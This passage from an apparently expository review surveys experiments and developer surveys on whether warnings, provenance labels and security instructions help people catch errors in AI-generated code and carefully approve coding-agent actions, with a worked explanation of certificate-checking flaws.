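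If people who take such a lesson then behave as they intend, the lesson could prevent harm without anyone having to check an answer. But someone who stops asking ChatGPT about chest pain also misses its correct answers. Whether she is better off depends on whether she calls a doctor or does nothing.

None of these trials followed employees through their ordinary work after a course on chatbot errors. Many firms give staff such training, including security briefings for programmers. They could test whether it helps by training some teams a few months before others and comparing how many errors each team catches.

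### Why knowledge and good use may not go together

Other studies measure what people already know about AI and how they use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. In a 2021 study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues, which Puppart and Aru cite, those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Because these findings compare people by what they already knew, they don't establish that courses on AI would make people more careful.

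Other evidence suggests the opposite. Fernandes and colleagues compared people's performance with ChatGPT's help to their own estimates of it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that everyone tended to overestimate their performance, and that people who knew more about AI overestimated it by more. Someone might conclude from this that courses on AI make people overconfident.

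Neither conclusion follows, because people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. A clinician who is familiar with machine learning may also have more experience treating patients, and so more reason to trust her own judgement when she disagrees with the AI. A course on machine learning would not give a colleague that experience. Similarly, someone who uses ChatGPT every day for tasks that go well may both learn how it works and grow confident in it, without the knowledge causing the confidence. Only a randomized experiment, in which some people are taught and others are not, can show what the teaching does.

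The findings also concern different outcomes. People may use AI less often and still be too sure of their work when they do use it. Zhou and colleagues measured a third outcome, trust, and found in their experiment that risk cards lowered it most among people who knew little about language models.

Surveys that ask people to rate their own knowledge have a further problem, which is that the ratings may not match how well people perform. In France, students' ratings of their familiarity with ChatGPT and their attitudes to it were practically unrelated to their scores on the science problems (a correlation of .01, where 0 means none). In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying what AI produces, but fewer reported having become better at judging whether it was accurate. One student, who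 had accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar part of tax law, concluded that judging such answers takes knowledge of the field. If so, a course in tax law may help people check answers about tax more than a course in AI would.

### How long the effects last

The French students took their test two days after the workshop, and the Estonian students took theirs within minutes. Nobody has yet shown that a lesson about chatbot errors still changes behaviour a month later.

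The closest evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), which followed people who had help from an AI fact-checker over four weeks. They judged claims more accurately while they could discuss them with the AI, but their accuracy when they then judged without it fell steadily from the first session to the last. Part of the decline happened within each session, so tiredness may have contributed. Watching an AI system correct one's mistakes is evidently not the same as practising alone, and a lesson in which a chatbot points out all the errors may have the same weakness.

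A lesson that people remember well can still go out of date. In October 2024, the Estonian text warned students that ChatGPT may fail at simple mathematics and logic, and included screenshots of such mistakes. A student who still remembered the warning two years later would be guarding against mistakes in simple logic that the best models now rarely make.

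## Experiments with programmers who handle generated code

Programmers can run generated code and see what it does, so it should be easier to check than most of a chatbot's claims. But they often don't know an AI wrote it, because pasted code shows no sign of its origin. Several experiments have therefore tested whether people handle code differently when they learn it came from an AI.

### Learning that an AI wrote the code

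Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people at an American university, most of them students, three small Java projects to check and repair. One project found the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, another was a calculator with buttons, and the third kept records of zoo animals. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, had written the important parts. The researchers had worded its prompts so that the code would contain twelve typical errors in total. For example, the code for a lion gave it feathers instead of fur.

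Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told beforehand that Copilot had written the code. The others were not told, and 11 of these 14 said afterwards that they had not realised it came from an AI. Both groups had 20 minutes for each project and could use Copilot to fix the code but could not search the web. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
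| Bugs fixed | 44.6% | 57.7% |
| Searches through the code, per project | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Uses of Copilot, per project | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| Time with eyes fixed on one spot, per project | 207 seconds | 254 seconds |

Those who knew about Copilot fixed about 1.5 more of the twelve bugs on average (p = .042) and reported more effort. The differences in searching and Copilot use could more easily be due to chance (p = .08 and .09).

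Of the experiments with provenance labels, this one gives the best evidence that a label can improve people's work and not just lower their trust. But some participants replaced whole passages with their own code, which can fix a bug that nobody has detected. Everyone also knew that they were supposed to look for faults, so the experiment cannot show whether the label would make someone start checking. Nor can it show whether the label would lead people to rewrite code that was fine, because every generated routine contained at least one fault.

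It is also unclear why the information helped. Participants tended to expect sound syntax and weak logic from an AI, so those who knew that an AI had written the code may have looked in better places. They may also have thought of using Copilot more because they had just heard about it. Tang and colleagues suggest that they paid more attention to the comments that had served as Copilot's prompts, but the reported ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in this group, which suggests the opposite.

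The paper's logs date from autumn 2022, so this version of Copilot is about four years old. Participants called some of its errors "ridiculous". In the grid project, Copilot had written the answers to the example cases into the program instead of computing them, so a person who tried only those examples would have seen correct results. Expecting a machine to make odd mistakes probably helped with such code, but it might help less with a current agent, whose mistakes may look more like a colleague's.

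A much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes. As part of the review, participants accepted or rejected a revision, a small change proposed in response to a reviewer's comment, which platforms such as GitHub let reviewers accept with a single click. Some participants saw a revision labelled as a person's work, and others saw one labelled as an AI's. The code was simple for some and complex for others, and the revision could be right or wrong.

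The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, whether the code was simple or complex. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. They may have put less effort into checking complex code because it takes longer to check and the same effort finds fewer errors. But the result would look the same if they had tried just as hard and missed the errors.

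Singh's experiment had many more participants than Tang's 28, so its result is harder to attribute to chance. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the comparison groups differed. Tang's participants worked on the code for up to an hour and could act on a suspicion by searching, running the code and rewriting it. A reviewer who has to accept or reject one suggestion can do less with a general suspicion. Most of Tang's uninformed students never thought about who had written the code, while Singh's reviewers were told it came from either a human or an AI. A reviewer who knows that people make mistakes too may be equally careful with both.

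*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the two experiments and concludes that the evidence on provenance labels is mixed and depends on the task and the outcome. Labels are also hard to apply to real work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one pull request may contain a framework written by a person, a generated routine, generated tests and later repairs by hand. A single label for the whole request hides this mixture, and labeling code does not check it. The text therefore advises teams to measure how reviewers behave and what they repair, not just how many changes are labeled.

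### A preference for human work

People who learn that an AI wrote some code may also reject it because they prefer human work. Tang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020, before chatbots became common, in which reviewers were less likely to accept pull requests that seemed to come from a machine.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) used deception to test this preference in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. The participants were 111 master's students and 14 professionals. The analysis covered 79 students and all the professionals, after excluding people who failed simple attention checks or did not agree to the use of their data.

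Each participant read about four real security flaws in open-source Java programs. For each flaw, they compared two patches, which are small changes meant to fix it, and chose the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written one patch and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two patches and let them choose again.

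| | Switched after hearing that a person wrote their choice | Switched after hearing that an AI wrote their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .004), but the test treats all 372 choices as independent, even though each person made four. Some participants admitted that they preferred the patch from a person.

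None of this shows that people became better at detecting errors, because those who switched exchanged one working patch for another. Every patch had passed tests designed to expose the flaw, and the researchers had confirmed by hand that it fixed the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. If one patch had been faulty, a preference for human work would have helped only if that patch was labelled as an AI's, and would have done harm if it was labelled as a human's.

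The preference was also limited. Even after learning that an AI had written the patch they chose, participants kept it in 83% of cases, and more than 70% of all explanations for final choices did not mention who had written the patches. The effect might be larger in ordinary work, because participants had already chosen a patch and written down their reasons, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. It might also be smaller, because the patches' origin was the only new information they received before choosing again, which may have led them to think it should matter.

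The 14 professionals showed no sign of the preference, but with only 28 choices under each label, a difference almost as large as the students' could have gone unnoticed.

Professionals also mentioned security in only 27% of the reasons for their first choices, compared with 49% for students, and mentioned good coding practices more often than students did. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew the patches had passed tests. That was reasonable in this experiment, but in ordinary work a reviewer may make the same assumption when all the tests have passed but none covered the flaw.

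### Code that looks finished

The appearance of code affects how people use it even when they know an AI wrote it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to spend up to ten minutes on a JavaScript puzzle. They then showed each programmer a solution and said that an AI had generated it. Participants could copy all, some or none of it. Some participants saw a solution with comments, which are notes in ordinary language that don't affect what the program does.

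The researchers compared each final answer with the AI's code to measure how much of the code the participant had adopted. Comments significantly affected adoption, whatever the participant's expertise. The experiment didn't measure whether participants detected errors, so it cannot show whether comments helped them understand the code or merely made it more attractive. Li and colleagues cite a study by Börstler and Paech that gives some reason to suspect the latter, because it found that comments made code seem more readable regardless of the comments' quality.

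The participants had to try the puzzle themselves first because the researchers had noticed, in pilot tests with five developers, that people who had not attempted it tended to copy the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem. This is only an informal observation, but it fits the idea that people check an AI's answer more carefully if they have already committed to their own.

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style of the generated code, often for its clear names and detailed comments, even though it was full of bugs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what practitioners have written, calls this quality "surface plausibility". It proposes that reviewers who are skeptical of AI code read it more deeply, find more faults and take longer. Tang's results are consistent with this, since the informed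 group fixed more bugs and reported more effort. In Singh's experiment, however, the AI label did not change reviewers' decisions, so either it did not make them more skeptical or their skepticism did not help.

Spotting errors in generated code may depend more on experience with a programming language than on doubts about AI. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a debugging experiment in which programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly, and fewer incorrectly, than those who had it. The paper conjectures that people who know a language very well develop an instinct for spotting hallucinations, which lets them use only the good suggestions. If so, a beginner who knows that AI makes mistakes would still lack that instinct.

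### Security flaws and overconfidence

A program can do everything its author wants and still let an attacker in, so people can easily miss security flaws when they try it out. A comparison in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows that early experiments disagree on whether AI makes these flaws more common.

The two best-known experiments date from 2022 and used OpenAI's Codex, now several generations old. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in three programming languages. Participants with AI wrote less secure code than those without it and were more likely to overestimate its security. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write part of a program in C. The students with AI wrote code that worked better, and their rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher.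 In a later experiment with 25 people, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security only on complex problems.

Perry's experiment is often cited as evidence that AI makes programmers overconfident. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) recounts a more hopeful result from the same experiment. Participants who were skeptical of the AI and worded their prompts precisely produced fewer vulnerabilities. But people who write precise prompts may know more about security, so this doesn't show that making someone skeptical would reduce vulnerabilities. We can't tell from any of these experiments how often a current agent writes insecure code.

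Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one without AI and one with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One task was to write code that opens an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to write code that lets a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission and without seeing the password. The developers could search the web throughout, and they knew the researchers would judge both whether their code worked and whether it was secure.

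Copilot helped developers get the programs working. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 minutes without it.

Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. Seven developers mentioned security in their prompts, but five had only copied a phrase from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked Copilot to review the Gmail code for security. Copilot recommended safer ways to store credentials, but the developer finished the task without making any changes.

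Most of the developers also thought their code was secure. After each task, they rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The standard was strict, so a score of zero is less bad than it sounds. Forgetting any one of several protections was enough to fail, and the researchers counted some omissions that are dangerous only in certain circumstances. Developers without Copilot also scored zero, so the result is little evidence against Copilot. Most of the developers lacked knowledge of security, and someone who has never heard of a protection will not notice that it is missing, however little she trusts the AI. In the earlier formula, telling developers that security mattered may have raised L, the loss they expected from an error, but it did not raise d, their chance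 of finding one.

### A connection that trusts every certificate

One of the mistakes in this experiment shows how insecure code can still work and so pass a casual check. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed document that links the server's name to its encryption key. The program should check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the name in it matches the intended server. Without these checks, encryption keeps the conversation private but doesn't establish who is at the other end.

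In Java, a component called a trust manager checks the signature, and programmers can replace that component with their own. The replacement must raise an error to reject a certificate. If its checking routine is empty, the program accepts every certificate, including forged ones.

Suppose a programmer asks for code that sends customers' orders to a company's server, and the answer contains such an empty routine. When she runs the program, the order arrives over an encrypted connection and she sees no sign of a problem. Repeating the test would not reveal the fault, because it has no effect as long as the program connects to the right server.

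Suppose an attacker controls the wireless network in a café where a customer places an order. The attacker intercepts the connection and sends his own certificate, which the program accepts. He reads the order, including the card number, and passes it on to the real server. The order arrives as usual, so neither the customer nor the company notices anything.

To find the fault, the programmer has to test what the program should refuse to do. She could set up a server with a certificate that no trusted authority has signed, and confirm that the program will not connect. Running the program normally cannot detect this error, so d is zero in the earlier formula and the check doesn't help even if p is high. A programmer who learns only that AI code is often insecure may not know about the certificate test or think to ask for it. She may instead run the normal test more carefully, which gives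 no protection against this error.

Only three of the 44 final solutions trusted every certificate. The setting probably kept the number low, because Mousavi and colleagues had set up every machine to recognise their server's certificate, so Java's standard trust manager worked without changes. Companies often use test servers whose certificates their machines don't recognise. The connection then fails with the standard trust manager, and accepting every certificate is a quick way to get rid of the error message.

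Related mistakes were far more common. For the last column of the table, the researchers later reopened the developers' saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices.

| Mistake in the connection task | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Corrected when the researchers asked for a security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or unspecified version of the encryption protocol | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 14 |
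| Trusting every certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 1 |
| No check of the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 42% |

The missing name check creates a similar vulnerability. An attacker can get a genuine certificate for their own website and present it in place of the company's. The signature is valid, so a program that never compares the names will accept it. The test with an unsigned certificate would not reveal this, so the programmer would also need to test with a valid certificate for the wrong name.

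One developer told Copilot to act as a security expert and asked for the connection code. The first answer trusted every certificate and contained the other two mistakes, but included a note that the trust manager needed a proper replacement before production. When the developer asked Copilot to check the code again for security, the new version used Java's standard trust manager.

Many users would not have followed up on such a note. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. ChatGPT brought up security without being directly asked in 69 of them, and the user followed up on it in 14 of those. In one case, ChatGPT mentioned a way to stop attackers from inserting commands into a database query, and the user asked for a version of the code that used it. But most of ChatGPT's remarks were general reminders to keep security in mind, no more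 specific than "Check important information".

Asking the model to review its own code can also miss problems. In the Gmail task, when the researchers asked for a review, the model neither corrected nor gave advice on three of the omissions, including the lack of two standard protections against an attacker who hijacks the login process. A developer who receives several sensible improvements from such a review may reasonably conclude that the code is now secure, even though the most serious gaps remain.

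### Instructions and warnings about security

Other experiments suggest that a more specific instruction works better. Yardim and colleagues asked people to write the code that stores passwords when users register on a website. A secure program stores only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that a thief who steals the database cannot simply read the passwords. The participants were 21 computer science students in 2023 and 80 freelance developers in 2024. The researchers told some to store the password securely, some to use an AI tool and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction.

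The security instruction significantly improved the freelancers' code, and it worked just as well when they also had to use AI. Those given both instructions wrote more secure code than people who did not use AI at all, so using AI did not stop people from writing secure code when they knew what to secure.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, where developers also knew that security mattered and nobody succeeded. The main reason may be that the password instruction specified what to protect, and one well-known technique provides most of that protection. An AI tool will usually supply that technique if asked. The connection and Gmail tasks needed several protections that many developers may never have heard of. The scoring also differed, since Yardim and colleagues graded solutions from 0 to 7 and gave credit for partial security.

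In interviews, 14 of the 21 students said that they did not trust an AI's suggestions about security, and 11 stressed the importance of checking its answers. Yet only two checked every piece of generated code before using it, and most pasted in at least some of it without assessing it. The interviews took place after the task, so some students may have described how they thought a careful programmer ought to behave. Two students who said they distrusted the AI pasted in generated code and still ended up with secure solutions.

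Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, came closer to testing a warning about an AI's errors. They gave 76 freelance developers a password task under four conditions. In three, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to recommend MD5, an old hashing method. Computers can calculate MD5 so quickly that an attacker can try huge numbers of guesses against a stolen database. The researchers tested warnings about insecure AI suggestions, security reminders, and official guidelines on storing passwords.

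These measures made participants more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those notified about the insecure recommendations accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was secure, and many of them were confident in their choice. They had been warned about this kind of error, so it is hard to attribute their mistake to not knowing that AI can be wrong. They may have thought the warning applied to other suggestions, or known too little about hashing to recognise a weak method.

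The 32% shows that a warning can reach people and still leave many of them unable to act on it. It is not the warning's failure rate, because some participants might have rejected the weak method without the warning. The assistant was also worse than a typical one, because the researchers designed it to recommend a method that security specialists have rejected for years.

### The experiment that is missing

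No published experiment appears to have compared programmers taught about the limits of AI models with an untaught group by counting the defects each group caught before merging generated code. This is the main gap in the evidence. In the experiments described here, researchers told participants where code came from, told them that security mattered, or warned them about a particular kind of suggestion. Explaining why models make mistakes and which mistakes to expect could work better or worse than any of these.

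*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for tests of which kinds of evidence, such as records of how someone checked the code, improve the review of AI-written pull requests. It also recommends tracking changes after they are merged to see which ones later cause defects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests comparing reviews of equivalent code when reviewers are told its origin and when they are not, using a team's real tools and workload.

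A direct test would randomly assign programmers to a lesson about model limits or to a lesson of equal length on another subject. Both groups would then review the same pull requests from a current coding agent. Some would contain known defects and others would be sound, so that researchers could tell better detection from a general reluctance to accept AI code. Researchers would also need to time each review, because better detection might not justify doubling the review time. A third group could receive a short list of tests to run, such as connecting to a server with an invalid certificate. If this group caught more defects than the one that learned about models, the main obstacle would be a lack of knowledge about how to check, rather than unawareness that checks are needed.

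Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of defects without the lesson and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual .05 significance threshold, researchers would need about 390 independent attempts to find a defect per group. If the lesson raised detection only to 55%, they would need about 1,560. Each reviewer could make several attempts, but one person's results tend to be similar, so more attempts would be needed. Tang and colleagues had 168 attempts per group, from 14 people with twelve bugs each.

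If researchers plant errors in the code themselves, they may choose the same ones that the lesson describes, and the test will then overstate the lesson's effect, as may have happened with the French school workshop. Errors that an agent makes unprompted are more realistic, but researchers can't be sure they have found them all. A separate team could collect errors from real projects after the lesson is written, and include some that the lesson doesn't mention.

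## What developers report about trust and checking

Experiments with programmers mostly use short, artificial tasks. Surveys and interviews cover ordinary work with current tools, but they rely on self-reports. In October 2025, the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 programmers and programming managers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's record of changes).

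### Doubt and checking in large surveys

Sonar asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". Only the 4% who chose "completely agree" counted as fully trusting, so the other 96% includes everyone who somewhat agreed. That is a low bar for doubt, since few programmers would completely agree with the same statement about a colleague's code or their own.

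Sonar again counted only complete agreement when it reported that 48% of developers agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". The other 52% includes people who somewhat agreed, and who presumably check most of the time. The headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* said that nearly half of developers "don't check" generated code, which the survey does not show. Sonar also reported that 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, but that figure includes partial agreement and would have been lower if only complete agreement had counted.

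The two headline results also can't show whether doubt leads to checking, because nearly everyone counted as doubtful. Only about 46 people fully trusted the code. The share of doubtful people who always checked it is 46% if all of the fully trusting people always did, and 50% if none of them did. Comparing people who somewhat trusted the code with people who distrusted it would be more informative.

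Some of the unchecked code may not have needed checking. Among respondents, 88% said their teams used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% said they used it for business-critical services. A developer who reads every line of a payment system but not of a throwaway prototype cannot truthfully say that she always checks. Tests or a colleague's review may also follow a commit. In an earlier Cloudsmith survey cited by ITPro, 67% of respondents said they actively reviewed code before deployment.

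The effort of checking gives people another reason to skip it. In Sonar's survey, 38% of respondents said that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less.

Sonar has a commercial interest in these results because it sells SonarQube, a program that checks code automatically. Its report includes a chapter that calls SonarQube "the essential verification layer for AI code". Sonar also promotes the finding that SonarQube users were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy such a tool may be more careful in other ways too, so the difference is weak evidence that the tool prevents outages. Sonar's commercial interest gives it a reason to choose cut-offs that make both distrust and neglect look widespread, though it doesn't make the survey answers false.

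Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, runs a much larger survey every year. The 2025 edition had 49,009 responses, collected between May 29 and June 23, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 43% a year earlier, and 46% distrusted it. Only 3% trusted it highly, close to Sonar's 4%. The two surveys therefore give similar results for the strongest trust, but a third of developers appear to trust AI when milder trust is included.

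Over the same year, the share of respondents who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents more use and less trust as the survey's main result. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, since people can use a tool more while trusting it less. But individual developers may not have lost trust. Different people answer each year, and some who had avoided AI because they distrusted it may have started using it and lowered the average level of trust.

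Three-quarters of respondents said they would ask a person for help when they did not trust an AI's answer. That is encouraging, but it covers only answers that people already doubt, so we can't tell from it how often they doubt a wrong answer.

In 2026, Stack Overflow changed its survey question about AI use to ask which kinds of AI tools or agents people use at work, so the usage figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. Our World in Data also notes that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, so respondents may not represent developers in general.

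Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (March 2026) reports a smaller survey that asked what stops developers from learning with AI. The most common answer was a lack of trust in the results, which 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users gave. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more. Only 1% used AI as their sole resource, and 58% combined it with technical documentation, so most had another source they could have used to check an answer.

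### Reviewing code and approving actions

In these surveys, checking means checking code. But a coding agent also runs commands, opens files, installs software and contacts other services while it works, and it often asks the developer's permission first. Deciding whether to approve these actions is separate from deciding whether to accept the code.

A code reviewer examines a change that already exists, usually by reading a diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. The reviewer can return to it later or ask someone else to look. But a developer approving an action has to predict its effects before it happens, often in the middle of another task, and those effects may never appear in the code.

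Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent asks to run a script that resets the database, and the programmer, who has approved twenty harmless commands that morning, approves it. The script deletes real customer records because the project's settings point to the live database instead of a test copy. The agent then corrects one line of code. Even a careful reviewer would accept the diff, because it contains only that line and the line is correct.

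Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half used agents daily. Most responded to LinkedIn posts or similar invitations, and the rest came through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The researchers asked how often participants approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% often did so for at least one type.

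| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Did not | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported knowing of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

People who said they reviewed code carefully were about as likely as others to approve actions without looking closely, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = .38). But people have different standards for careful review, so their answers may be a poor measure of how carefully they read code.

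One specific habit, inspecting diffs, was more informative. The 56% who did this gave unexamined approval less often to four types of action: reading sensitive files, using private or regulated data, changing the settings of live systems, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Alternatively, people who inspect diffs may control their agents more closely in general.

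Other good review habits were less consistently linked to careful approval of an agent's actions. People who checked unusual cases were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, but people who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read sensitive files without close review. Wu and colleagues could test 76 combinations of review habit and type of action, and only six showed a relationship after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

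Approving an action without close review is sometimes reasonable, since a glance may be enough for a familiar command, and some agents work in an isolated copy of the project where a bad command does little harm. But in the survey, people who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The most common safeguard, which 63% used, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions, but an approval step protects little if people approve without looking.

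### Why people who know of incidents may approve less carefully

The larger difference in the table is between people who knew of an incident or concerning practice and people who reported knowing of none. The question was broad and covered, for example, generated code that contained passwords. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

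Wu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.02 for the difference, which falls to 2.76 after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents and how they were recruited. Starting from 43%, an odds ratio of 2.76 corresponds to about 68%, and its 95% confidence interval, 1.32 to 5.78, corresponds to a range of about 50% to 82%. The true difference could therefore be quite small, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

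Knowing of incidents may not make developers more careful, but that wouldn't explain why those who knew of them approved actions without close review more often. If this knowledge had no effect and the groups were otherwise alike, both would do so equally often. Something else must raise the aware group's figure, and it could hide a real benefit of awareness.

Heavier use is one possible explanation, because people who use agents more may hear of more incidents and also grow tired of requests. The adjustment hardly changed the ratio, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. The survey did not count requests, and a daily user may handle five a day or two hundred.

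The difference may also be due to riskier work. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. If people who do such work also know of more incidents, their answers would contribute to the pattern, and the adjustment did not account for the kind of work. However, people should check more when errors can do more harm, so it is unclear why these respondents would check less. They may rely on other safeguards, such as compulsory testing before release, or face more requests than they can examine.

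Some respondents may be more candid than others. A developer who admits to having seen a leaked password may also admit to approving requests without reading them, while one who wants to seem careful may deny both. A habit of choosing high answers would have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found the same association after excluding 12 people who had given the same answer for all seven types of action, but this would not exclude people who tended to choose high answers but varied them slightly.

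Careless approval could also cause the incidents people know about. For example, a developer might carelessly let an agent read a file of passwords, and the agent might copy one into the code. The survey measured both approval habits and knowledge of incidents at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

Most people who knew of an incident still approved some actions without a close look, which suggests that knowing about incidents is often not enough to make developers check. It doesn't show that teaching developers about incidents makes them careless. Most respondents did worry about the risks, with 62% very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands.

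People who worried more took some precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their prompts, but they were no more likely to use safeguards on the agent itself. This fits the idea that people act on a threat when they know a workable response. Judging a long command takes more knowledge than deleting a customer's name from a prompt, because the user has to understand what each part of the command does.

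### Stricter standards for AI-written pull requests

Developers say they are more demanding when they review AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about both kinds.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
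| Starts with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves the change and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

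When asked directly, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests, 27.6% required about the same and 11.3% required less. The question about doubt described a part of the change that was probably correct but that the reviewer could not verify in the time available. Many respondents therefore say they would refuse to approve such code, not just distrust it.

Developers reported using about as many kinds of check for AI-written code as for human-written code, an average of 2.9 compared with 3.0, but the kinds differed. For AI-written code, 50% asked for clarification, compared with 71% for human-written code, and 65% ran or inspected tests, compared with 52%. About a fifth rewrote some of the logic themselves to verify it, compared with 11% for human-written code.

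Respondents therefore used tests more often for AI-written code but were less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve a change. Their caution is reasonable if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, since both may contain the same mistake, as in the account-deletion example.

A stricter standard does not guarantee that reviewers will catch more faults. The survey did not show how many of the changes people would block were faulty, and blocking a sound change is underreliance. A reviewer who always demands extra proof of AI-written code, even when the author has supplied good evidence, wastes time she could use to check riskier changes.

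The comparison may also exaggerate how differently people behave toward AI-written and human-written code. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, with the human-written version first, so respondents could see what the researchers were comparing. Some may have given a stricter answer for AI because that seemed responsible. Still, about 35% said they trusted AI-written pull requests at least as much as human-written ones.

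In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where each reviewer saw only one label, labeling a revision AI-written had no detectable effect on reviewers' decisions. Perhaps reviewers are stricter in real projects because AI-written pull requests often come with other warning signs, such as a very large change or an author who can't explain it. The experiment's small revisions would not have had these signs.

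### A colleague's AI code and one's own

About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents admitted to sometimes accepting an agent's code without fully understanding it, to avoid spending time rewriting it. This might suggest that developers vet a colleague's AI code more strictly than their own, since 43.9% would typically block an AI-written pull request over an unresolved doubt.

The surveys don't establish that. They had different respondents, and someone who usually blocks doubtful changes may still "sometimes" approve code she doesn't understand. *Plausible Is Not Enough* compares AI-written code with human-written code, and neither survey compares a colleague's AI code with the respondent's own.

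There are good reasons to expect a difference, though. A reviewer who blocks a colleague's pull request gives the colleague more work, but a programmer who rejects her own agent's code has to fix it herself. But she also knows what the task was for and may have watched the agent work, so she could reasonably ask for less evidence than a stranger would.

Reviewers seem to suspect that some developers don't check the code their agents write. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which reports other answers from the same 239 practitioners, many wrote that they now ask whether the person submitting generated code has tested and understands it. One recalled pull requests that looked "pasted from a tool". In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 33.9% wanted an AI-written pull request to come with a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16.3% for human-written ones.

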